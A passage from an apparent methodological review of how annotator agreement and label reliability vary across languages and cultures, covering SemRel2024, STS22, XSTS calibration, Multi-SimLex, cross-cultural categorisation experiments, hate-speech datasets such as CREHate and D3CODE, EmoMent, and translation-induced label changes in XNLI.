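Annotators agreed more about meaning in Marathi than in Algerian Arabic, but the sentences, the pairing methods and the number of annotators also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to culture alone.

The number of annotators matters fairly little. More answers per set make each half more stable, but the usual formula for this effect (Spearman–Brown) puts Hindi at about 0.89 with two annotators per set instead of four, which removes only 0.05 of the 0.30 gap between Hindi and Algerian Arabic. Chance in the choice of sentences is not a serious explanation either, although it was for HUME's samples of 30. Even Indonesian, the smallest dataset, has 504 pairs, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.68 to within about 0.05.

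The two Arabic datasets make a better comparison. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe a single group of annotators for both, made up of two men and two women with university degrees, aged 23 to 56. Reliability was 0.86 for Standard Arabic and 0.64 for Algerian Arabic. If the same four people judged both datasets, their culture can't explain the gap, but the sentences might. Most of the Standard Arabic came from talks on science, art and society, while most of the Algerian came from everyday conversation, where the link between two lines often depends on the situation. One Algerian pair, in which a speaker mentions a couplet from a song and the second sentence is the couplet itself, scored 0.50.

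The Telugu test set has a reliability of 0.96, but the training and development data, which annotators judged in a separate round, have 0.79. Both rounds used four annotators per set. This difference of 0.17 within one language is about half the range across all 13 languages. The 0.96 figure is in some doubt, however, because *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (Ousidhoum, Muhammad and colleagues, 2024), an account of the competition that used the data, lists test set reliabilities of 0.79 for Telugu, 0.93 for Hindi and 0.92 for Marathi. All three match the training figures in *SemRel2024*, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. The text of the competition paper still gives 0.96 as the highest reliability, although that figure does not appear in its table.

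### Extreme pairs look more reliable

Reliability depends on the items as well as the people. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose two groups of equally careful annotators rate sentence pairs from 0 to 1, each with an error variance of 0.02. The first group's pairs have true scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, a variance of 0.03, so the ratings have a reliability of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02), or 0.60. Half of the second group's pairs have true scores near 0.08 and the other half near 0.92, a variance of 0.18, so the ratings have a reliability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02), or 0.90. The difference comes entirely from the spread of true scores, so the groups would swap reliabilities if they swapped datasets.

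Best-worst scores can't spread that widely. Even if annotators agreed perfectly on a strict order, the variance would be only about 0.07, because they would seldom pick middling pairs as the most or least related in a set. In SemRel2024, the choice of items matters mainly through near-ties. The guidelines tell annotators to choose at random when two pairs are equally related, so two people with identical views will match on such a pick only half the time. A pair of unrelated sentences makes agreement more likely. One Telugu pair, which combines a cricketer's retirement with a fatal road accident, scored 0.02, so nearly everyone who saw it must have called it the least related.

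The table fits this explanation. All five languages without randomly paired sentences have a reliability of 0.77 or less, and all eight languages with them except Algerian Arabic have 0.80 or more. But there are only thirteen datasets, and they also differ in other ways, so the table can't prove that random pairs caused the difference. Spread also can't fully explain reliability, since Indonesian has among the lowest reliability even though its scores cluster around three separate levels. Ousidhoum and colleagues released all the individual answers, so it would be easy to test the explanation directly by selecting pairs with the same spread of scores in each language and computing reliability again.

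Low reliability also lowers the models' scores. A model's expected correlation with noisy gold scores is at most about the square root of their reliability. This ceiling is about 0.88 in Algerian Arabic and 0.99 in Marathi, after allowing for the full set of answers being more reliable than half of it. The best competing teams reached 0.68 and 0.91. Dividing each result by its ceiling gives 0.77 and 0.92, so noise in the gold scores may account for about a third of the gap between the two languages.

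### News stories in ten languages

The pairs in STS22 come from SemEval-2022 Task 8, a competition on the similarity of news articles. They include the Russian pairs that El Assadi and colleagues later found faulty. The competition's annotators received much more training than most benchmarks provide, then rated the pairs on a four-point scale. *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* (Chen, Samory and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and extends the data from 9,868 pairs to 26,555.

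Twenty-five paid annotators, recruited at three research institutions, rated trial pairs and met to discuss them, aiming for agreement on 30 carefully chosen pairs before starting on the real ones. After that, they and the researchers discussed the annotators' disagreements every two weeks. The annotation software also showed the annotators how they ranked on agreement with their colleagues.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, large differences between ratings count more than small ones. Alpha was 0.77 for whether two articles cover the same story, but only 0.46 for similarity of style and 0.38 for tone. These figures pool all ten languages, so they don't show whether Turkish annotators agreed more than Polish ones. The training also makes a high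 alpha harder to interpret, because annotators who can see their agreement ranking have a reason to guess what colleagues will say. An outsider with the same written guidelines might agree with them less.

Chen and colleagues report the average similarity for each language on a scale from 1 to 4. It is 2.76 for English pairs and 1.99 for French ones. For pairs with one article in each language, it is 2.94 for German and English but 1.21 for French and English. French and English newspapers covered the same events in early 2020, so the low figure most likely comes from how the researchers found the pairs. They looked for articles that named the same people, places and organisations, and used a statistical model, retrained on each new batch of labels, to help choose what to annotate next. Evidently, few of the 103 French–English pairs they found this way were matches.

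### Low agreement among English speakers

Agreement about meaning can be low even when everyone is reading the same language. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight fluent English speakers from a university community to compare 90 pairs of chatbot answers, each pair answering the same question. Three people rated each pair from 1 to 5, separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written and laid out).

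| | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average rank correlation between two annotators | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Ratings within one point of each other | 82% | 84% |
| Same rating when a pair came up again | 19 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

The three annotators compared two answers to a question about what a linear graph is. They scored the answers' similarity in meaning 4, 3 and 2, but all scored their similarity in form 1.

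Alpha is almost twice as high for form as for meaning, yet the share of ratings within one point is nearly the same. The choice of items probably explains part of this. Qiu and colleagues left out the answers that an embedding model scored as most and least similar, which narrowed the range of similarity in meaning. They also edited some answers to add or remove features such as headings and bullet points, which widened the range of similarity in form. When ratings bunch together, chance would produce little disagreement, so even small differences between annotators lower alpha.

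Much of the 82% agreement could be due to chance. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if both picked only from 2, 3 and 4.

The repeated pairs are better evidence that the annotators were not guessing. When a pair came up again with the two answers in reverse order, nobody's meaning rating changed by more than one point. Some may have remembered their first rating, since the session was short. Still, the annotators seem to have had steady standards that differed from person to person. Some of the difference could be strictness, but they also ranked the pairs differently, since the rank correlation, which ignores strictness, was 0.45.

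The alpha of 0.33 came from English speakers at a university, but if a multilingual dataset reported the same figure for one language, readers might well look for a cultural reason. It is not a benchmark for STS, because whole answers are harder to compare than single sentences.

### XSTS, a scale for two languages at once

Licht and colleagues, most of them at Meta, needed scores comparable across languages to decide whether a translation system was good enough to release. XSTS stands for cross-lingual semantic textual similarity. An annotator who knows both languages sees a sentence and its machine translation, without being told which is which, and scores how closely the meanings match. The examples in the guidelines are in English.

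| Score | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than half of the core concepts in common | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
| 2 | Some details in common, but an important difference | James voted for Biden; Biden voted for James |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | Sailors set out on a rainy Tuesday morning; the same, without the rain |
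| 4 | Paraphrases that differ in tone, formality or emphasis | "so-called human rights country"; "country of alleged human rights" |
| 5 | The same in both meaning and style | "What's up yu'all?"; "Howdy guys!" |

A clumsy translation can still get a 5, because the scale ignores fluency. Licht and colleagues regarded fluency as more subjective, and many of their source sentences were social media posts that weren't fluent to begin with.

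Licht and colleagues tried XSTS on six languages, with professional translators as annotators. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa and averaged over translation into and out of English, was 0.55, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary five-point quality scale. This version of XSTS had only four points, which may have made agreement easier, but they report that a later study with five points confirmed the finding.

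| Language | Kappa, into English | Kappa, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Estonian | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Spanish | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Mongolian | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Indonesian | 0.12 | 0.99 |

Indonesian has the lowest agreement in one translation direction and the highest in the other. Licht and colleagues had the same annotators for each language pair judge both directions, so the annotators' culture cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is an uneven mix of scores for the translations into English, which can bring kappa close to zero.

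### Correcting for strict and lenient groups

Even when the annotators in each group agree well, a strict group makes the translation system it scores look worse than a lenient group would. To measure strictness, Licht and colleagues gave every group the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a machine translation into English and a human translation of the same source. Earlier annotators had agreed on the scores for these pairs, with 200 pairs at each point of the scale.

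The correction is the agreed average minus the group's average on this calibration set. If the agreed average is 3.0 and a group averages 3.2, the group is lenient by 0.2, and the researchers subtract 0.2 from its average for the translation system. They first take the median score for each sentence, so they correct the group as a whole rather than each annotator.

Fourteen groups, one per language, took part in the main study. The table shows the results for five languages translated into English.

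| Language | Raw score | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | −0.30 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | −0.41 | 4.47 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | −0.02 | 4.73 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | +0.04 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | +0.49 | 4.19 |

The Slovenian group scored the same English sentences 0.90 points higher on average than the Bulgarian group did. Translation from Slovenian scored 1.18 points higher than translation from Bulgarian before the correction and 0.28 points higher after it, so about three-quarters of the original gap came from the annotators. Bulgarians in general may not be strict, though, because each language had only one group, and a second group of Bulgarian translators might have been lenient.

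No true scores exist to check the corrected ones against, so Licht and colleagues compared them with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The correction raised the correlation with BLEU from 0.90 to 0.95 for translation into English, where every system was scored against the same English references, and from 0.80 to 0.85 across both directions. The correction helped in both directions, but BLEU is a crude measure and there were only 14 languages.

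They also tried a different anchor, assuming that human translations are equally good in every language and adjusting each group's scores to match. This helped less, and the assumption is doubtful because error rates in Flores varied so much between languages.

### What the correction cannot fix

The correction adds the same number to all of a group's scores, so their order doesn't change. It helps with comparisons between languages, but it doesn't reduce disagreement within a group or correct the scores of a group that uses only the ends of the scale.

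Large corrections tend to overshoot. Licht and colleagues found that when a group's average on the calibration set was more than about half a point off, it became a poorer guide to how that group judged translations. Corrections can also push a score off the scale. A system with 4.8 and a correction of +0.3 would get 5.1 out of 5. They therefore proposed a moderated version, which for upward corrections is:

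corrected score = x + tanh(5 − x) × tanh(correction)

Here x is the raw score, and the function tanh stays close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1. The system with 4.8 now gets 4.86. At a raw score of 3, the same correction still adds 0.28.

A harder problem is that annotators compare two English sentences in the calibration set, but compare English with their own language in their real work. Licht and colleagues call this a fair objection and assume that people apply the same standard to both. But a translator might well be stricter about formality in Hindi, where the choice of pronoun can be rude, than in English, a second language.

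Survey researchers make a similar assumption when they use anchoring vignettes. People who rate their own health from "poor" to "excellent" may mean different things by "good", so researchers also ask them to rate short descriptions of invented people, such as a man who has back pain and can walk only 200 metres. If respondents in one country rate this man's health higher than respondents in another do, researchers adjust the self-ratings. For this to work, people must judge themselves and the invented man by the same standard, and understand his description in the same way in every country. The XSTS anchors stay in English, which avoids translation, but annotators must then read English well, and they may not judge as other speakers of their language do.

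Both methods also treat a difference in standards as a bias to remove. That is right for comparing translation systems. But in a study of whether Bulgarian and Slovenian readers have different ideas of equivalence, the 0.90-point difference would be the finding, and researchers would want several groups from each country before believing it.

### How researchers use XSTS now

*No Language Left Behind* adopted XSTS with calibration in 2022, using Flores sentences that had been translated and then translated back. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a system for translating speech and text, used the moderated correction and up to 30 annotators per language pair. Three people judged each sentence pair, with calibration pairs mixed among the real ones. When a group's calibration scores were too far off, the researchers could exclude its results or retrain the group.

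The newest version, XSTS+R+P, appears in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages. The second of its two annotation rounds covered 57 translation directions among 80 languages. The researchers stopped early in several directions because more than 80% of the first batch got the lowest score, meaning both systems had failed to produce even minimally meaningful translations.

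These human scores are now also used to train models that score translations automatically. BLASER 3 learned from 1.6 million scored translations, including 422,000 with XSTS scores, to predict the score from the source and the translation alone. Each scale in the training data is converted to a range from 0 to 1, which doesn't remove differences in strictness between groups of annotators. Unless someone corrected the scores beforehand, the model could learn to score translations into one language lower because its annotators were strict. The main test would not reveal this, because it computes a rank correlation within each translation direction and then averages the results.

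BLASER 3's correlation with human scores averaged 0.62 for pairs of languages with plenty of translation data and 0.49 for pairs with little. The model may be less accurate for the second group, or the human scores there may be less reliable. Data on how closely the human scorers agreed in each translation direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

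## Studies in which different populations judge the same items

For XSTS, 14 groups of translators scored the same English sentence pairs, so only the judges differed. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of culture, but XSTS had only one group per language. Other researchers have used similar designs with more people, mostly to study word meanings, how people group objects, and offensive language.

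People's judgements can differ between populations or within each one, and majority labels don't show which. Suppose large samples of people in countries A and B judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree on each of three invented items.

| Item | "Same" in A | "Same" in B | Two people from A disagree | One person from each country disagree |
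|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp divide | 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Slight lean | 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Countries A and B will have opposite gold labels for an item whether their populations disagree sharply or lean only slightly in opposite directions. But if they lean only slightly, people from A are almost as likely to disagree with a compatriot as with someone from B. If both populations are evenly split, the countries don't differ at all, yet a small panel from each will reach opposite majorities half the time.

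### The same word pairs in 12 languages

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-SimLex*, asked native speakers of 12 languages to score 1,888 word pairs from 0 (no similarity) to 6 (perfect synonyms). Translators put the original English pairs into the other 11 languages, so all annotators judged the same concepts under the same instructions. At least ten people per language scored every pair.

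The table shows the average correlation between two annotators of the same language, the correlation between each language's average scores and the English ones, and how often a second translator chose the same words in a sample of 100 pairs.

| Language | Between two annotators | With English averages | Same words from second translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue Chinese | 0.73 | 0.75 | 81% |
| English | 0.70 | – | – |
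| French | 0.70 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Mandarin | 0.68 | 0.78 | 87% |
| Finnish | 0.65 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Kiswahili | 0.62 | 0.66 | 81% |
| Welsh | 0.62 | 0.83 | 81% |
| Polish | 0.61 | 0.82 | 85% |
| Estonian | 0.58 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.80 | 81% |
| Hebrew | 0.57 | 0.78 | 99% |
| Russian | 0.53 | 0.78 | 98% |

Across all 66 pairs of languages, the average scores correlate at between 0.63 (Mandarin and Kiswahili) and 0.86 (Mandarin and Yue). These correlations look higher than those between speakers of the same language because they compare averages over at least ten people, not single annotators. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages from two such panels in the same language should correlate at 0.92 to 0.97. The observed correlations are well below this, so the 12 sets of scores differ by more than annotator noise. Correcting for the noise raises the range only to about 0.66 to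 0.89.

(The ceiling may be slightly too high. Vulić and colleagues asked annotators to reconsider scores that were far from everyone else's, then discarded the annotators who agreed least with the rest. Both steps raise agreement within a language.)

Many of the differences come from the languages' vocabularies. English speakers gave "large" and "big" a 5.9, while Spanish speakers gave the translated pair 2.7. Translators weren't allowed to use the same word for both halves of a pair, so when their language had only one everyday word for the idea, they had to pair it with a word more distant in meaning. "Bank" and "seat" scored 0 in English and 5.1 in Spanish, because *banco* also means "bench". "Woman" and "wife" scored 0.9 in English and above 4 in Kiswahili and Welsh. Vulić and colleagues suggest culture as one explanation, but also point out that some languages have no separate word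 for "wife".

On average, the second translator chose the same word 85% of the time. If the mismatches occurred at random, another translator would have chosen at least one different word in about 28% of the pairs. But inconsistent translation does not explain low agreement among a language's own annotators, since Hebrew and Russian have the most consistent translations and the lowest agreement.

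Languages spoken near each other had more similar scores (the correlation between geographical distance and difference in scores was 0.65). Vulić and colleagues suggest that contact between cultures may lead people to categorise things in similar ways. But neighbouring languages also borrow words from each other and can share the same double meanings. Mandarin and Yue, which had the most similar scores, have largely the same written language.

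The same concepts received an average score of 2.61 in French and 1.28 in Kiswahili. Correlations are not affected by this difference, which may be due to lenient scoring by the ten French speakers as easily as to anything about French.

Word pairs are only indirect evidence about sentences. Nobody would read *banco* as a bench in a sentence about a loan, and a translator can usually keep a sentence's meaning even when one word has no equivalent. Sentences also differ in ways that isolated words can't, such as who did what to whom. Agreement about sentences could therefore be higher or lower than agreement about the words in them.

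### Grouping by category or by relationship

Psychologists have long given the same items to different populations. In one common task, people choose the two most closely related words from a set of three, such as "monkey", "panda" and "bananas". They can pair monkey with panda because both are animals, which is a shared category, or monkey with bananas because monkeys eat bananas, which is a relationship. As in sentence clustering, people must decide for themselves what makes things belong together.

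Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave ten such sets to 43 European American students and 250 bilingual Chinese students. The Americans answered in English, and the Chinese students answered in either English or Chinese, assigned at random. Each person's score was the number of relationship choices minus the number of category choices.

| Group | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
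|---|---|---|
| Mainland students in Beijing | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Mainland students in Michigan | 4.6 | −0.5 or −0.7 (the paper gives both) |
| Hong Kong students in Michigan | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Singapore students in Michigan | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The Americans clearly preferred categories, and none of the Chinese groups did. The Americans also differed from Chinese students tested in English on the same campus, so neither the language of the test nor the location explains the whole difference. However, English was a second language for many of the Chinese students, and students who go abroad may not be typical of their country.

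Language had a separate effect. Mainland students chose relationships more often in Chinese than in English, and the difference was greatest among those living in Michigan. For students from Hong Kong and Singapore, where children learn English early, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The sets in this experiment allowed 14 relationship pairings but only 11 category pairings. This imbalance affected every group, so it doesn't by itself explain why the groups differed, but it makes any group's overall preference hard to interpret. In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues balanced the sets and tested 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong once in each language, about two weeks apart. Again, only the Beijing students gave different answers in the two languages. But no Americans took part, so the comparison with Americans comes only from the unbalanced sets.

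This complicates benchmark studies that use bilinguals. If the language itself prompts them to think differently, comparing their judgements of a text and its translation does not isolate the effect of wording.

Saalbach and Imai (2007), in *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, raise a different objection to testing bilinguals. Students from Hong Kong may answer more like Americans because their culture is more Western or because they have thought in English since childhood, and their answers can't separate the two explanations. Saalbach and Imai instead tested 23 students in Beijing and 24 in Berlin, each in their own language. On items such as whether a flower goes with a tree (same category) or a vase (relationship), the Chinese students chose the relationship 64.0% of the time and the Germans 65.5%. The difference is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the study could have missed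 a modest cultural gap, but the Germans did not show the preference for categories that Ji and colleagues had found in Americans.

The question asked may have affected people's judgements more than their country did. Ji and colleagues asked which items were "most closely related", while Saalbach and Imai asked which "best goes together", which may encourage people to think of relationships. When Saalbach and Imai asked other students to rate similarity on a scale from 1 to 7, both nationalities rated the category pairs as more similar than the relationship pairs. For example, "flower" and "vase" go together better than "flower" and "tree", but are less similar. The ratings still differed between cultures, with a smaller gap between the two kinds of pair for the Chinese students. But when asked whether two objects were likely to carry the same bacteria, the Germans gave relationships more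 weight relative to categories than the Chinese did.

Results also depend on the choice of items. In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues gave 70 Americans and 88 Italians 84 sets to judge, such as matching a cow with either grass or a chicken. The share of relationship answers for each set was very consistent across people (reliability 0.92 to 0.96), but each person's tendency to choose relationships was much less consistent across sets (0.29 to 0.37). Two studies with ten or fourteen sets each could therefore reach different conclusions because they used different sets.

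Carstensen and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that southern Italians choose relationships more often than northern Italians. The odds were about 1.7 times as high, though the interval runs from barely above 1 to 2.6. Both groups were native speakers of Italian and answered the same questions, so a benchmark with one row for "Italian" would hide the difference between them.

Attempts to reproduce other reported differences between American and Chinese thinking have had mixed results. *Cognitive diversity in context*, a study of 240 children aged 3 to 12, found differences on three of the four tasks it repeated.

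### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

When every population reads the same English text, translation cannot cause differences in their judgements. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build the CREHate dataset, described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They recruited 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 online posts as hate or not hate. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority judgement became that country's label.

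The panels from all five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Cultural differences may not explain all the disagreement on the rest, because panels of five would often disagree even if they came from one country. Lee and colleagues therefore also drew pairs of panels at random from all 25 annotations of each post, ignoring nationality, and repeated this 100,000 times. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates based on how much the annotators within each country disagreed.

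| Two panels of five people | Posts with the same majority label |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten pairs of countries | 78.8% |
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |
| Randomly mixed panels | 81% |
| Two Australian or two British panels (estimate) | 82% |
| Two Singaporean or two South African panels (estimate) | 79% |

On average, two countries disagreed on 21% of the posts and two mixed panels on 19%. If disagreements among mixed panels followed the same pattern as those among countries, five panels would be unanimous on about 61% of posts, not far above the 56.2% for five countries.

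Lee and colleagues emphasise that such gaps are very unlikely to arise by chance. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa is more than eight standard deviations below the average for mixed panels. But a standard deviation here is only 0.8 percentage points, so even a small gap can be highly statistically significant.

Mixed panels are also an imperfect baseline, because any difference between the countries adds to the disagreement within each panel. Two panels from the same country would be better, but five annotators per country are too few to form them. Krippendorff's alpha within each country can be used to estimate how well two such panels would agree. It was 0.46 in the United States, 0.43 in Britain, 0.41 in Australia, 0.35 in South Africa and 0.34 in Singapore. By this estimate, Australia and Britain agree about as well as two panels from either country would, while agreement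 between Singapore and South Africa is about five points lower than between two panels from either country. Nationality therefore seems to matter for some pairs of countries, but even for Singapore and South Africa, most of the disagreement would also occur between people from the same country.

Differences in recruitment could also explain those five points. Lee and colleagues recruited through the platform Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. The two lowest agreement figures involve Singapore. The United States and Britain were one of the two closest pairs despite using different platforms, so a change of platform doesn't always lower agreement. But Tictag's users may differ from Singaporeans in general.

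People from different countries agreed less about posts that needed local knowledge. Average agreement was 80.5% on posts from an older dataset with a mostly American outlook, and 76.2% on posts that Lee and colleagues collected from the other four countries, which included local slang and political parties. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 38% to subjectivity. The most common single reason was sarcasm, which can depend on culture but also causes disagreement among people from the same place.

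The ranking of models varied by country. GPT-4 matched the labels best in every country, with 80.6% accuracy on the American labels and 74.7% on the Singaporean ones. OPT, an older open model, ranked last of the five models in four countries but third on the American labels. The lower-ranked models differed by only a few points, so a small shift in the labels was enough to reorder them.

### Offence in 21 countries

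*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated how offensive 40 comments were, from a pool of 4,554, all in English. At least three people from every region judged each comment. Participants then answered a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty, purity and respect for authority, and the researchers used the answers to group the participants into six clusters.

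The figures for agreement below are corrected for chance. The ratio compares agreement inside a group with agreement between its members and everyone else.

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
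| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Chinese cultural sphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Most cohesive moral cluster | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |
| Least cohesive moral cluster | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

People from one region usually agreed slightly more with each other than with outsiders, but agreement was very low in both cases. The ratio of 1.36 reflects a small difference between two low values, 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with outsiders.

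Davani and colleagues chose comments that were likely to cause disagreement, so ordinary comments would produce higher agreement. Half of the chosen comments came mostly from the middle of an earlier toxicity scale, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

Grouping people by moral views did not separate them much more cleanly than grouping them by region. One cluster had the highest agreement in the study, at 0.18, but members of another agreed less with each other than with outsiders. People in this second cluster endorsed the fewest moral statements, so they may have had little in common beyond what they rejected, and some may have answered carelessly. The cluster that endorsed the statements most strongly came largely from sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab countries and India's region, so its agreement may reflect region as well as values.

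Davani and colleagues also list comments that four regions considered offensive and the other four did not, as examples of how recruiting from one region could change a dataset. With three people per region, chance can easily produce such splits. If people in every region were evenly divided about a comment, the majority votes of eight three-person panels would split four to four 27% of the time. On comments that mention social groups, the standard deviation of the eight regional majority votes averaged 0.47. If each vote counts as 0 or 1, the standard deviation of eight coin tosses would average about the same, 0.46.

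Pooling many comments gives better evidence of differences between countries. Annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the rest in the scores they gave overall. So populations can differ in how readily they call things offensive even when a three-person panel reveals little about any one comment. Davani and colleagues cite an earlier study by Salminen and colleagues that summarises this pattern in its title, *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

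All participants in D3CODE reported being highly proficient in English, which makes the Brazilian or Chinese participants less typical of their countries. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were more likely than the others to say they did not understand a comment (6% of the time, against 2% to 4%). Their English was presumably no worse, so they may have been more willing to admit it.

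### The same judges and different posts

*EmoMent* (Atapattu, Herath and colleagues, 2022) reverses the design by having the same judges label texts from two countries. It uses Facebook posts about mental health, 757 from Sri Lankan groups and 2,045 from Indian ones. Three Sri Lankan postgraduates in clinical psychology labelled all the posts, using eight categories such as sadness, anger and suicidal thoughts.

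Fleiss' kappa was 0.90 on the Sri Lankan posts and 0.74 on the Indian ones. Agreement was higher on the Sri Lankan posts in every category, with the largest gaps for "other" (0.78 versus 0.52) and for anxiety or stress (0.94 versus 0.71). Atapattu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' better understanding of mental health in their own country. This is plausible because people describe distress through local idioms and family situations that an outsider could misread.

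But the posts differed in other ways. The Sri Lankan ones averaged 188 words and the Indian ones 93, which gave annotators more to go on in the Sri Lankan posts. Many of these were in Sinhala, and machine translation into English may have replaced varied wording with a few standard phrases for sadness or stress. Searches with Sinhala keywords may also have found more explicit cries for help. The mix of labels, which affects kappa, may differ between the countries too. With this many posts, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

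Adding three Indian psychologists to judge both sets would help to separate these explanations. If familiarity were responsible, they should agree more on the Indian posts. If they too agreed more on the Sri Lankan posts, those posts would probably be easier. Matching posts on length, original language and labels would provide a partial check without new annotators.

Even if familiarity does raise agreement, Sri Lankans and Indians may still read the posts the same way. The Sri Lankan annotators might have made scattered mistakes on the Indian posts but, on average, chosen the same labels as Indian annotators would.

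### From offence and emotion to meaning

Judgements of offence depend on people's values in a way that judgements of similarity and topic mostly don't. Someone's views on loyalty or purity may affect whether they find an insult acceptable, but have little bearing on whether they think two sentences about a sleeping dog mean the same thing. The comments in D3CODE and many of the posts in CREHate were also chosen to be contentious. Populations could well differ less on ordinary sentence pairs.

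The evidence on emotion is less clear. Annotators in HUME reached a kappa of only 0.39 on emotion, far below both figures in EmoMent, where trained psychologists read longer posts. Agreement about emotion therefore varies between datasets, and results from one emotion dataset may not carry over to another.

Local knowledge is more likely to affect judgements of sentence meaning too. Someone who doesn't recognise a South African political party may misread a post attacking it or reject a passage that answers a query about it. The CREHate results suggest that any effect should be concentrated in items with local references.

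Differences in strictness probably carry over as well, since annotators' standards also varied in MIRACL's relevance judgements and in the XSTS scores for similarity.

The grouping experiments bear more directly on topic and similarity, but their implications for sentence clustering are unclear. A topic such as travel already groups a hotel, a visa and a mountain path by situation rather than by category of object. A population that prefers to group by relationship might therefore find such topics more natural, or it might divide the sentences into different situations. The implications for annotation guidelines are clearer. If people think a flower goes best with a vase but is more similar to a tree, annotators in two languages could give opposite answers merely because one set of guidelines translates "similar" as "related".

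## XNLI and SEA-BED, and what translation does to sentence pairs

Translation can change a benchmark's items as well as its guidelines. In a test made of sentence pairs, the gold label records how the two sentences relate, and that relation can change even when each sentence is translated fairly well.

XNLI is the standard multilingual test of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. Given the premise "You don't have to stay there", the hypothesis "You can leave" follows (entailment), "You need to stay in that exact spot!" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "You can go home if you want to" may or may not be true (neutral). To build *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 2,500 English sentences from ten sources, including phone calls, government documents and a novel, and crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every sentence.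 Professional translators translated the resulting 7,500 pairs into 14 languages, from French to Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers copied the English labels to the translations. The SIB-200 team later did the same with topic labels.

Four more crowdworkers labelled each English pair, and Conneau and colleagues describe the gold label as the majority of the five votes. However, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) point out in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that the released data keep the label that the hypothesis's writer was aiming for. One crowdworker writing in English therefore determined the gold label in all 15 languages, even if the other four disagreed.

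### Can readers of the translations recover the labels?

Conneau and colleagues searched the translations for pairs whose relation had changed and found one in Chinese. In English, "upright" had supported a hypothesis about standing, but the translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Such cases were hard to find, which they took as a sign that they were rare. Two bilingual annotators then relabelled 100 English and 100 French pairs, and matched the original English labels 85% of the time for the English pairs and 83% for the French.

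That is reassuring for French, although with samples of 100 the difference between the two languages is uncertain by about ten points either way. The check did not cover the other 13 languages. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, repeated it in Hindi and Urdu. Htet and Dras (2025), in *Myanmar XNLI*, did the same for a Burmese version they built with volunteers. *OCNLI* (2020), which introduces a test originally written in Chinese, reports the same check for XNLI's Chinese pairs.

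| Study | Text that annotators read | Matched the XNLI label |
|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | English original | 85% |
| Conneau and colleagues | French, human translation | 83% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | English original | 90.5% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Urdu, human translation | 60% |
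| Agrawal and colleagues | Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |
| *OCNLI* | Chinese, human translation | 67% |
| Htet and Dras | English original | 71.25% |
| Htet and Dras | Burmese, human translation | 63.25% |

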